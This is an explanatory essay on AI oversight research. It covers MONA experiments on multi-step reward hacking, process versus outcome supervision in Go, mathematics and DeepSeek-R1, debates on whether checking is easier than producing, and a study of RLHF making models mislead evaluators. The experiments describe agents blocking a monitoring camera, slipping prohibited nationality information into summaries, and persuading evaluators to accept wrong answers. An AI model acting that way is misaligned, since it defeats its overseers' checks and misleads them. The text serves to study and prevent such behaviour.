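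MONA relies on the overseer's foresight when an early step must prepare for a later one, but its good result here required little foresight because the preparation was easy. Lindner told Filan that each application contained only about five to ten relevant facts and that the researchers did not limit the summary's length, so the agent could repeat nearly everything. He also thought stronger training might still teach a MONA agent to pick up accidental traces of nationality in its own summaries, though this would be less likely if the prohibited information were more complex than a choice between two nationalities.

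### Why simulated results brought the problem back

Farquhar and colleagues then changed the source of approval in the loan task. They passed each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which accepted or rejected the applicant, and used the reward for that decision as their approval of the summary. The agent was still trained to look only one step ahead, but it quickly learned to write summaries that led the copy to decide by nationality.

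One-step training had removed the agent's reason to cooperate with its own later decisions, but the agent could still cooperate with the copy. When a summary carried the prohibited information, it led the copy to a decision that matched the biased label and earned a higher reward. The extra reward was credited to the summary as approval, and no one asked whether the copy had decided fairly.

In the example of the four plans, an accurate simulator that reported only measured results would raise the manager's estimate of Plan C from 3 to 12 and her estimate of Plan D from 2 to 15. To accept the first correction without the second, she would also have to examine how each plan achieved its result.

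*MONA three month later* warns against letting a person use a highly accurate simulator to see the future and then rate whether they like it.

Filan noticed that a little more foresight can make an overseer less safe. As with a prediction market, she may foresee the impressive figures but not the trick behind them, and it would be safer if she foresaw neither. For example, if an agent proposed setting up a company or computer program to make a profit, she might correctly predict that it would succeed without being able to tell how. Lindner agreed that this could go wrong, but expected that people who could predict a good result would usually understand how it came about. He also saw an advantage in simulating results instead of waiting for them, because the overseer gives her verdict before the agent's actions can affect her judgement.

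### Blocking the camera

A two-step task cannot show much about long plans, so the third experiment used a simple computer game that can run for 50 moves. The agent moves around a four-by-four grid that contains two boxes and a hole. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per move. A camera monitors the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to push in one box and stop. But if the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and earn a second point.

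The researchers based the overseer's approval on the reward they wanted, which was +1 for the first box and −1 for any other. They calculated the best policy for that reward and used its value function as the approval. The game is small enough to calculate the agent's best policy for any horizon without training a neural network. With this approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in one box, as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent became more likely to block the camera.

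The experiment's approval was ideal for the designers' intended task, which is a stronger assumption than the first theorem makes. The theorem's ideal overseer knows the best policy for the measured reward, which in this game is to block the camera. The experiment therefore tested whether MONA keeps an agent doing the intended task when its overseer knows exactly how to do it.

The researchers made the overseer less reliable by adding random errors to her ratings. With larger errors, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task consistently. Even with large errors, the agent performed well without cheating at some horizon, but the researchers could identify that horizon only because they knew what cheating looked like. Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all, but it cheated less than an agent with a very unreliable overseer.

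In another version, the agent had to use one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The harder it was to cheat, the further ahead the agent could safely look. Farquhar and colleagues note that designers of a real system would not know how complicated the simplest cheat was, so they would have to guess cautiously. Making the grid larger changed little, since it lengthened both the intended task and the cheat.

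They also repeated the comparison with neural networks, using a common training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In ten runs of each kind, ordinary training generally led to cheating and MONA to the intended behaviour. They then started with an agent that always cheated, and MONA trained it to stop in about as many steps as it took to teach a new agent the task. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, because only keeping agents from discovering the cheat could not have helped an agent that already knew it.

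### An overseer that has to learn

A real overseer would not have a perfect solution to consult. Heath, an independent researcher, used the camera game to test an overseer that learned to judge actions from examples. One simple statistical model estimated how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour, and another estimated how likely it was to lead to cheating. The overseer's approval was the first estimate minus the second.

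Heath compared the best of these overseers with the results that Google DeepMind had released for PPO:

| Training | Cheated | Behaved as intended | Failed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA with a learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% | about 88% |

Heath does not give the last figure, but it follows from the other two in its row. The first two rows come from DeepMind's data, so they do not independently confirm the original result.

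The agent trained with the learned overseer never cheated, but it hardly ever completed the task either. Heath thinks it failed mainly because training was so short. The best agent had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings were run only once. Longer training might have produced a competent agent, or one that cheated. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, and that the overseer may have been too weak to teach it anything. Ordinary training stopped after the same 1,536 steps would be a useful comparison, because if that agent did not cheat either, the result would not show that the learned overseer prevented cheating.

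The drop from 99.9% to 11.9% therefore shows that the original success depended on higher-quality approval than any learned overseer has yet provided, even in a game on 16 squares. It does not measure what people lose by using a realistic overseer.

### The missing measurement

All three of the original experiments contained a plan like D but none like C. In the coding task, the rater already leaned towards thorough tests. In the loan task, a good summary only had to repeat the facts, and in the camera game the overseer had a perfect solution. The agents therefore could not find an excellent strategy that their overseer would have underrated. MONA's agents earned less measured reward in all three, but the difference came from cheating by the agents they were compared with.

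*MONA three month later* explains that the group deliberately designed the tasks to bring out multi-step reward hacking so that they could study it. In early versions of the coding task, Gemini was so unlikely to cheat that both methods produced safe agents. The group also tried a multi-agent auction task, but the results were inconclusive. The experiments therefore show that MONA can prevent a reward hack that ordinary training would reinforce, but not how often such hacks would arise in ordinary work or how much useful performance MONA would sacrifice when there was no hack to prevent.

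Developers already widely use one kind of approval-based training, in which they train chatbots on people's ratings of single replies. *MONA three month later* describes this as very similar to MONA, since the training does not account for anything after the reply. But a chatbot can answer most questions without preparing for later steps, so its success is weak evidence about whether such training would work for an agent that has to design an aircraft.

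Collecting approval takes money and time, and Lindner told Filan that it probably costs more than MONA saves in computation. MONA needs slightly less computation than ordinary training because it does not pass rewards back through a long task. In some of his group's experiments, though, MONA agents learned from fewer attempts because they discovered good first steps sooner and could then explore from there. Lindner thinks MONA could plausibly improve the performance of current systems, but he does not consider the question of efficiency settled.

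Lindner said the group had hoped to demonstrate MONA on realistic tasks but had not managed to. When they began, language-model agents rarely tried anything sensible enough for reinforcement learning to build on. By 2025 he expected such a demonstration to be much easier. He suggested choosing a task for which people wanted the best possible agent, then testing which kind of approval worked best. No one appears to have published such a study or an independent replication of the MONA coding and loan experiments.

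The Go experiment that Filan proposed to Lindner would measure the loss more directly. The overseer would be an existing program about as good as a strong amateur. The experimenters would train one program using the overseer's estimate of each position as approval, and another, with the same resources, on wins and losses alone. In Go, a plan that scores well cannot turn out to be bad, so the difference in strength between the two programs would show how much is lost by keeping to moves that the overseer can recognize as good. The second theorem suggests that the approval-trained program should play at least as well as the overseer, provided the estimates are accurate, but it does not predict how much better. Lindner liked the idea and noted that open-source versions of AlphaGo already exist. Filan thought an enterprising graduate student could do it, perhaps with computing power donated by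 volunteers.

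## How imitation and step-by-step supervision compare with training on outcomes

Nobody has yet measured how much useful performance an agent loses when training rewards only what its overseer approves, but researchers have spent years comparing systems trained to copy people, to satisfy a judge who marks each step, and to reach the right final result. Most of this work is in Go, mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. The comparisons give some idea of how much and what kind of capability outcome-based training adds. If it mostly makes a system use familiar strategies more reliably, people could approve those strategies, and a system trained on approval might be only slightly less competitive. If it produces new strategies, the loss in competitiveness depends on whether people can recognise them as good.

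### Go without human games

AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol, first learned by imitating human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and knew only the rules (DeepMind, 2017). Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that its network learned to predict both the moves its search would choose and who would win. After each game, every position the winner had faced was marked +1, even if it came a hundred moves before the game was decided.

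To test the value of training on human games, the researchers trained a second network of the same design to predict experts' moves. It predicted those moves, and the winners of professional games, better than AlphaGo Zero's self-taught network did. But it played worse, and AlphaGo Zero could beat it within the first 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had played in Seoul by 100 games to 0.

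AlphaGo Master learned partly from human games and still became superhuman, beating leading professionals 60–0 online. Its method was otherwise almost the same as AlphaGo Zero's. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, then beat Master 89–11. This suggests human games held Master back a little, but Master also used hand-chosen information about the board, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the human games.

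AlphaGo Zero's self-play also produced new strategies. It rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals use, and eventually preferred variations they had not known. It learned ladders, a kind of capturing sequence that beginners learn early, only late in its training.

Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from looking ahead during play. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the full program scored 5,185. Its network scored 3,055 without search, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui.

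### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Language models write out their reasoning, so people can grade each step as well as the answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reported the first thorough comparison of these two kinds of feedback, using school word problems with whole-number answers.

For the process-based method, the researchers trained a language model to copy worked solutions that people had written. For the outcome-based method, they showed the same model five worked examples and had it write 96 solutions to each training problem. They then trained it on the solutions that reached the right final answer, regardless of their reasoning, and repeated the cycle. In the test, each model wrote 96 solutions to a problem, and the researchers selected an answer either by taking the most common one or by using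 a *verifier*, a second model that estimates whether a solution is right.

| Training | Choice of answer | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying human solutions | Most common | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Most common | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Copying human solutions | Verifier | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Final answers only | Verifier | 16.6% | 12.4% |

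The two methods reached almost the same accuracy, although the outcome-based one required people to provide only the numerical answer to each problem, not a full solution. But its correct answers more often came from bad reasoning. For example, when asked how many face masks a man uses every two days, the model correctly answered 12, but its reasoning included the false statement that there are "2 days in a day".

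The figures for faulty reasoning are rough. Two people checked each solution, and the 19.8% would be 7.9% if both had to find a mistake, or 31.7% if one was enough. Still, the difference was in the same direction with and without the verifier.

The verifier in the table was trained only on final answers, yet its verdicts on individual steps matched human verdicts 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier to learn than working out the answer. They warn that the verifier's agreement with people may not carry over to other fields, because in mathematics a bad step rarely leads to a right answer. At the parcel firm, skipping awkward addresses lowers the reported cost, so a verifier trained on that figure would learn to favour skipping them.

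Uesato and colleagues also point out that feedback on steps requires people who understand the work. Developers can train a system to lay out computer chips by measuring each chip's area and power consumption, but they would need experts in chip design to judge each step of the layout.

### A better judge

About six months later, step-by-step feedback did better on harder problems. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, hired people to mark about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4. The markers stopped at the first mistake in each solution. The researchers used these marks to train a verifier that estimates the probability that each step is correct, and multiplied the probabilities to score the whole solution. A solution with ten steps at 0.99 each scores about 0.90. If one step drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.18.

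The verifier trained on individual steps chose among many solutions to each problem and picked a correct one for 78.2% of the test problems. The verifier trained on final answers learned from about ten times as many solutions but did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On more than 200 questions from recent mathematics, physics and chemistry exams, the step-trained verifier got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained verifier and 61.3% for the most common answer.

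The two large verifiers had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also trained smaller ones on identical sets. To save money, they used the large step-trained verifier to mark these solutions. The small verifiers trained with feedback on steps again did better. Lightman and colleagues think this is because most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so a verifier learns little from being told that an attempt failed. When it is told where the first mistake is, it also learns which earlier steps were sound.

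Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. They did not know whether this would hold outside mathematics. The result is also limited because they trained only the judge. The model that wrote the solutions never learned from the judge's scores, so it could not learn to fool the judge.

### Why DeepSeek rewarded only the answer

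The Chinese company DeepSeek tried using step judges in training and gave them up. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers describe training a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They started with a *base model*, a language model that has learned only to predict text, and trained it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They skipped the usual first stage, in which a model copies good solutions, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

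The model earned one reward for a correct answer, or for code that passed its tests, and another for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places. Nothing in the reward depended on whether the reasoning was any good. For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions, and training compared each solution's reward with the group's:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

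Suppose four of the 16 solutions are correct and, ignoring format, a correct solution gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training applies a solution's advantage to all of its steps, so a pointless detour on the way to a right answer also gets +1.7. If all 16 solutions are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

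On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%, far above the average human competitor's score. Its solutions grew longer during training, and it began checking its work and trying other approaches without anyone rewarding it for doing so.

DeepSeek gave three reasons for not using step-level reward models. First, it is hard to define where one step of general reasoning ends. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic marking may be poor and human marking is too slow and costly at scale. Third, once a learned model supplies the reward, the system being trained finds ways to exploit it. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that such models are good at ranking finished answers, as Lightman and colleagues also found. Stuhlmüller similarly distinguished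 checking a finished model from training one. *DeepSeek-R1* also says that DeepSeek's failure does not prove the approach cannot work.

Rewarding only the answer left R1-Zero with reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, the researchers first trained on thousands of readable examples, then added a reward for keeping to one language. That reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek accepted the loss to make the reasoning easier to read.

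Imitation also did well in DeepSeek's experiments when the model being copied was strong enough. A 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning scored 47.0% on the AIME, while another from the same family, trained to copy R1's solutions, scored 72.6%. But R1 had itself learned from outcomes, so this imitation still depended on outcome training. Byrnes also argued that a copy does not keep learning as the original did.

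### What pass@k measures

R1-Zero's base model could already solve some AIME problems, so perhaps training only made it succeed more often. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If its chance of success on one attempt is *p*, its chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 256.

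Pass@k can therefore rank two models differently depending on *k*. For example, on a test with two problems, a base model might solve the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, it might solve the first 90% of the time and never solve the second.

| Attempts allowed | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

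The trained model is nearly three times as good for someone who wants one answer, but it can solve only one of the two problems that the base model can solve.

### Whether training finds anything new

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them on every test when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

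They also tracked one model during training, and its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while its pass@256 fell. On an AIME test, a base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could. For two of those problems, the researchers measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that it was quite likely to. A model trained to imitate a stronger one, by contrast, beat its base model at every value of *k*. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but does not teach them new ways to reason.

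Lucky guesses could explain part of the result. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that large values of *k* can mislead for this reason. It proposes counting a problem as solved only if at least a given share of the model's solutions to it are correct. With a threshold of one half, the trained model in the two-problem example would get credit for one problem and the base model for none.

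Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. They read the base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest solvable questions in a school-level set and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the questions. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Guessing probably doesn't explain most of their results.

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) posed a stronger challenge, reporting that prolonged reinforcement learning can uncover strategies that the base model does not produce even in a very large number of attempts. But in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), one extended run suddenly got worse at competitive programming, and the researchers had to reset parts of the training process before it could improve again. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's gains shrank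 after thousands of steps, and that performance then levelled off or declined.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) suggests that both sides were partly right. It followed individual problems through training instead of comparing totals. The trained model learned to solve a fair number of problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve others, and the losses increasingly offset the gains. A model that gained eight problems and lost twelve, for example, would have a lower pass@256 than before. When the researchers restricted training to the hardest group of problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

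*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to problems where the right answer is present but rare. Training does harm in those cases, but helps when the model's most common answer is right. With DeepSeek's groups of 16 attempts, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has an 85% chance of failing all 16. The problem then gives no signal to preserve the right answer, which could disappear as training on other problems changes the model. The paper recommends treating preserving rare good answers, strengthening common ones and discovering new ones as separate jobs, because rewarding outcomes alone mainly strengthens common ones.

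Most of this evidence comes from problems that a model solves in one long answer. Agents may be different, since they can learn from the results of their actions. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) examined 30 programming tasks that a model failed in all four attempts before reinforcement learning and passed at least once afterwards. Four failures are weaker evidence than 256 that a model cannot solve a task. A model with a 5% chance of success would fail four times in a row 81% of the time, so the model may already have been able to solve some of these tasks.

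At the other extreme, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) looked inside models doing arithmetic and found that training had changed which answers they gave, but not how they internally represented errors in their reasoning. This fits the view of Yue and colleagues, though only for arithmetic.

Reinforcement learning on outcomes therefore seems mostly to make a model more reliable at what it could already do, and to add some new solutions when training is long or concentrates on hard problems. The balance may be different in the largest systems, since much of the detailed evidence comes from models of 32 billion parameters or fewer.

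Neither result directly measures a loss of competitiveness. Someone has to recognise the one right answer among 256, which is easy with a test suite but very hard with plans for a delivery network. Outcome-based training is therefore valuable for the reliability it adds, even if it produces no new solutions. A solution the base model can already produce may also be new to people. For example, the model might produce, once in a thousand attempts, a plan that no dispatcher would think of or be able to judge. Outcome-based training could make that plan the model's usual choice, but this would not count as a discovery on the pass@k measure.

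### How much information a final result contains

Feedback on each step seems to contain far more information than a single final result, and Lightman and colleagues' experiments support this. But in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that the advantage of step-by-step feedback is limited under certain conditions. They consider an agent that learns from a fixed set of records, each of which lists the situations and actions in one attempt but gives only the total reward.

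The method looks for a rule that assigns a reward to each step so that the rewards in each record add up to that record's total. Similarly, if the parcel firm knew every decision from past quarters but only the total saving for each quarter, it could estimate what each decision contributed by comparing quarters that shared some decisions but not others. Any learning method that needs step rewards can then use the estimated ones.

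With high probability, the resulting error in predicting a policy's total reward is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / N)

*H* is the number of steps, *N* is the number of records, |R| is the number of reward rules considered, and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. The true rule must be among those considered.

*C* measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, of how often the new policy would take an action in a situation to how often the records contain that action there. Suppose a task has ten separate choices, the records contain each option half the time, and the new policy always picks the first option. Each of those picks is twice as common under the new policy, so *C* is 2, but the complete sequence of ten first options is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as common. Jia and colleagues showed that *C* is enough for learning from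 totals. Earlier theory suggested that such learning might depend on the ratio for complete sequences, which grows exponentially with the length of the task.

They therefore say that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, "up to polynomial factors in horizon". Those factors can still be large. If *H* grows tenfold, *N* has to grow a thousandfold to keep the error bound the same.

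The coverage condition matters more for novel strategies, because if the records never contain an action the new policy would take, *C* is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. For example, a firm that had never sent its vans out in an unusual order could not learn from its records that doing so would work.

An agent that can try things for itself is not limited to an archive, but final results alone are not always enough for it to learn efficiently, even on short tasks. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, found a method that learns efficiently from final results in many such settings. They also constructed a two-step task in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the complexity of the reward. With a reward after each step, that number grows roughly with the square of the complexity.

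Both papers also assume that the step rewards add up to the outcome the designer wants to maximise, but an overseer's approval need not add up to that outcome. The parcel manager's low opinion of the bookkeeping scheme is useful because it conflicts with the measured result, and analysing past totals would not reveal it.

### Step scores that come from outcomes

Many developers now score steps without human labels. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) trained a step-scoring model on automatically generated data and used it in reinforcement learning. As *MM-PRM* (2025) explains, the technique is to stop a solution after a given step, have a model finish it several times, and count how often it reaches the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed after one step and only two of eight after the next, the second step was probably a mistake.

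These scores measure whether a step tends to lead to right answers, even though they look like process-based supervision. A step that people would find baffling can therefore score high, and so can one that sets up a cheat. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) explicitly combines the two kinds of judgement by scoring each step on its own correctness, then adding a discounted bonus if the finished solution is right.

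The alternative is to check steps by rule. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned judge of steps can be fooled in the same way as a learned judge of results. It proposes building solutions from operations that each declare what they accept and return, so that software can check every step against its declaration. It also mentions recent work that trains step judges with formal verification tools instead of human marks. For an agent acting in the world, however, it notes that whether an action was correct is often unclear and has to be estimated from later outcomes. Software could confirm that the parcel agent's planning step took in a list of addresses and returned a list of routes, but this check would not show whether the routes were sensible, so someone would still have to judge that in advance.

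### How these methods differ from approval-only training

Several of these methods score individual steps, but most also let the final result influence how training treats earlier steps. AlphaGo Zero labeled every position with the winner of the game, DeepSeek gave a whole solution the same advantage, and Math-Shepherd's scores depend on how continuations end. MONA's protection against multi-step cheating depends on removing that influence, so the success of these methods does not show that training on approval alone could compete.

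The *advantage* of a step is how much better the expected outcome is after taking it than if a given policy had chosen the step. Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantages of any policy, even a poor one, can serve as ideal step rewards, as long as training maximises their total over the whole task.

The parcel firm's four plans show what the total adds. Suppose the usual policy is the dispatcher's, which earns 5, and the manager's estimate for each plan is what the dispatcher would earn by taking over after its first step.

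| Plan | Advantage of first step | Advantage of later steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the usual rounds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, lockers at stations | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| C, the strange order | −2 | +9 | +7 |
| D, the bookkeeping scheme | −3 | +13 | +10 |

An agent that considers only the first step's score, as under MONA, picks B. An agent that adds up the scores for the whole plan picks D, or C if D is unavailable. The step scores are the same for both agents. A firm could therefore truthfully say that it supervised every step and still have trained its agent to do whatever produced the best final figures.

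One experiment by Uesato and colleagues comes closest to approval-only training in these studies. For each step, treated as a separate task, the model proposed 96 candidates, a verifier trained on human marks picked the best, and the model learned to write steps like it. The final answer had no direct effect on which steps the model learned from. This model got 12.9% of final answers wrong, compared with 12.7% for a similar model trained with a verifier that had learned only from final answers. Their rates of faulty reasoning were also similar, at 3.8% and 3.4%.

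On this task, judging each step separately barely reduced performance. But the researchers still relied partly on outcomes. They built the step verifier by further training one that had learned from final answers, and they used final-answer accuracy to decide which round of training to keep. The human markers were also given a correct solution, and any competent adult could solve the problems, so the markers never had to judge a step whose purpose they could not see.

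## Can people recognise a good plan they could not have made?

The people who marked steps for Uesato and colleagues could have solved the problems themselves, but the overseer of a more capable agent would often have to judge work she could not have produced. Requiring her approval has little downside if she can usually tell good work from bad; otherwise, it will block some of the best plans and let some harmful ones through.

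### Whether checking is easier than producing

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano argues from practical experience of research and development that checking work is much easier than producing it. He is responding to Yudkowsky's argument that people could not verify the most important work an AI might do for them, such as research on AI safety.

Jan Leike, another safety researcher, gives some everyday examples in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023). Finding a bug in a large program is hard, but a programmer can quickly confirm one if someone shows her the faulty line and an input that triggers it. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and people choose between smartphones they could not build. In computer science, the class of problems called NP is a formal version of the idea. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to any of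 these problems, but most experts believe some of them take far longer to solve.

Leike accepts that the rule has exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature, and he doubts that anyone has a good way to recognise good economic policy. But he expects the rule to hold for academic research, including research on AI safety.

The best-known argument against the rule starts with household goods. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth (2024) expects that if he researched his keyboard, water bottle, carpet or refrigerator in depth, he would usually find a fault that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He did not know to look for it in the shop, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix it. He and Christiano once argued at length about single-hose portable air conditioners. These blow hot air out of the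 window, which draws warm air into the house through other gaps, but a buyer who feels the cold air at the front may never notice.

Wentworth expects people who delegate work to AI to get results with the same kind of hidden fault, because they won't know what to pay attention to. He thinks there is almost no chance that Christiano is basically right about checking, but a significant chance that people will manage to hand most safety research to AI anyway.

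One commenter had the opposite experience with household goods. When they looked into popular products, they mostly found clever features they had not appreciated. They added that a buyer has little time and only wants something that improves her life, so it hardly matters if months of research would have revealed a better design. Another commenter explained that checking a program can sometimes be harder than writing one, because the writer can keep to techniques she understands, while a reviewer has to deal with whatever is in the program. A third said that a good reviewer who can't follow some code will ask for an explanation or a simpler version, so the danger is code that she wrongly thinks she has understood.

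Christiano and Wentworth are partly talking about different things. A buyer may be far better at choosing refrigerators than at building them, and still miss a fault that a week of testing would reveal. For an overseer, the important question is how harmful the missed faults are, even if checking the work takes her much less effort than producing it would have. Training could make Wentworth's problem worse. A manufacturer takes years to adapt its products to what buyers notice, whereas a training procedure can adapt an agent to its overseer's ratings over many thousands of attempts. If the parcel manager never notices how tired the drivers are, her ratings won't train the agent to avoid tiring them. If tiring them out improves something she does notice, her ratings will encourage it.

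### Proofs, products and plans

How well someone can check a piece of work depends on the kind of work. Everything that makes a mathematical proof valid is written in the proof. People can test a finished product, but only in the ways they think of. A plan whose effects come later cannot be tested yet, so the overseer has to predict how the world will respond.

In the discussion of his post, Wentworth describes several cases where work is harder to check than it looks. If a contractor sends him part of an app, he can run the code, but he can't learn from that whether it has a security hole. He could use a tool to prove that the code meets a specification, but writing an exact specification in the tool's language could take as much work as writing the code. If he reads a paper about a certain protein's role in inflammation after skull surgery, he can look for statistical tricks and clumsily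 invented data, but the paper doesn't contain enough information for him to know whether its result is correct.

His most troubling case is a project that succeeds only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. The product fails at launch. The worker who built one of the backup connectors cannot tell, even with hindsight, whether he did his job properly, because tracing the fault would be a large and expensive project of its own.

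It is often hard to tell which decisions in a long-term plan caused its results. Suppose the parcel firm loses a fifth of its customers two years after adopting its agent's plan. In the meantime a rival has opened, fuel prices have risen and the agent has changed a dozen things, so the firm doesn't know what caused the loss. Training on outcomes therefore doesn't remove the difficulty of judging such plans, because the measured result may be weak evidence about any particular decision.

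The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay on automating safety research, sorts fields by how people evaluate work in them. In some, they can check whether a number went up, such as a model's score at predicting text. In what he calls normal science, they rely on experiments and on formal methods such as mathematics, and experts have a good record of reaching agreement. In conceptual fields such as philosophy and futurism, people mostly have to judge claims by thinking about them, and their record of reaching agreement is much weaker. Economics is difficult partly because economists often can't run controlled experiments. A business strategy eventually produces a number, the firm's profit, but Carlsmith notes that such results are slow to arrive and that there may be few to learn from.

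### What experts learned from superhuman programs

Games offer the best evidence that people can absorb ideas they did not come up with. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach top chess players something new from AlphaZero, a program that learned the game only by playing against itself.

The researchers first looked for concepts inside the program. They defined a concept as a unit of useful knowledge and represented each one as a vector, a list of numbers that picks out a pattern of activity in AlphaZero's neural network. To find the vector *v* for a concept, they solved this problem:

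minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to the constraints that define the concept

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in *v*. Keeping this sum small pushes many of those numbers to zero, which removes information that the concept doesn't need. The method used AlphaZero's search as well as its network, so it could find concepts that explained a whole sequence of moves.

The researchers then kept a concept only if learning it helped another AI agent that had not known it, and only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. They turned the remaining concepts into puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters.

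In one example, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and keep attacking on that side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage.

All four grandmasters became better at finding AlphaZero's moves after studying its choices in example positions. They worked out the pattern from the examples, without a verbal explanation of the concepts, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans. Schut and colleagues suspect that experience teaches people which ideas belong in which positions, whereas AlphaZero applies ideas more freely.

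The study shows that people can learn some machine knowledge, but not how much. The researchers had already discarded the concepts they couldn't teach to another program, and they tested only four people, all exceptional players. The grandmasters also improved at agreeing with AlphaZero, which is a good measure of learning in chess because AlphaZero is much stronger than any person. But a parcel manager who learned to predict her agent's choices might only have learned to share its mistakes.

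The evidence from Go covers far more players. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021 with the choices of a superhuman program. Professionals made significantly better decisions after such programs appeared. They also played previously unrecorded moves more often, and these moves became associated with better decisions. However, a comparison between periods cannot easily separate players who understood the new ideas from players who had memorised a program's recommendations.

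### How training can mislead the people who judge it

The way developers train an AI system can also make people worse at judging it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people would rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether ordinary RLHF would make a model more convincing without making it more accurate.

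The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. For the first task, 35 experienced readers had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the second, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge the program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. For each task, they judged answers to 250 questions, written by the model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them.

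The researchers trained one version of the reading model using people's judgements of similar arguments, and another using general ratings of chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to train on, so they rewarded the programming model when its code passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

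| Task and training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
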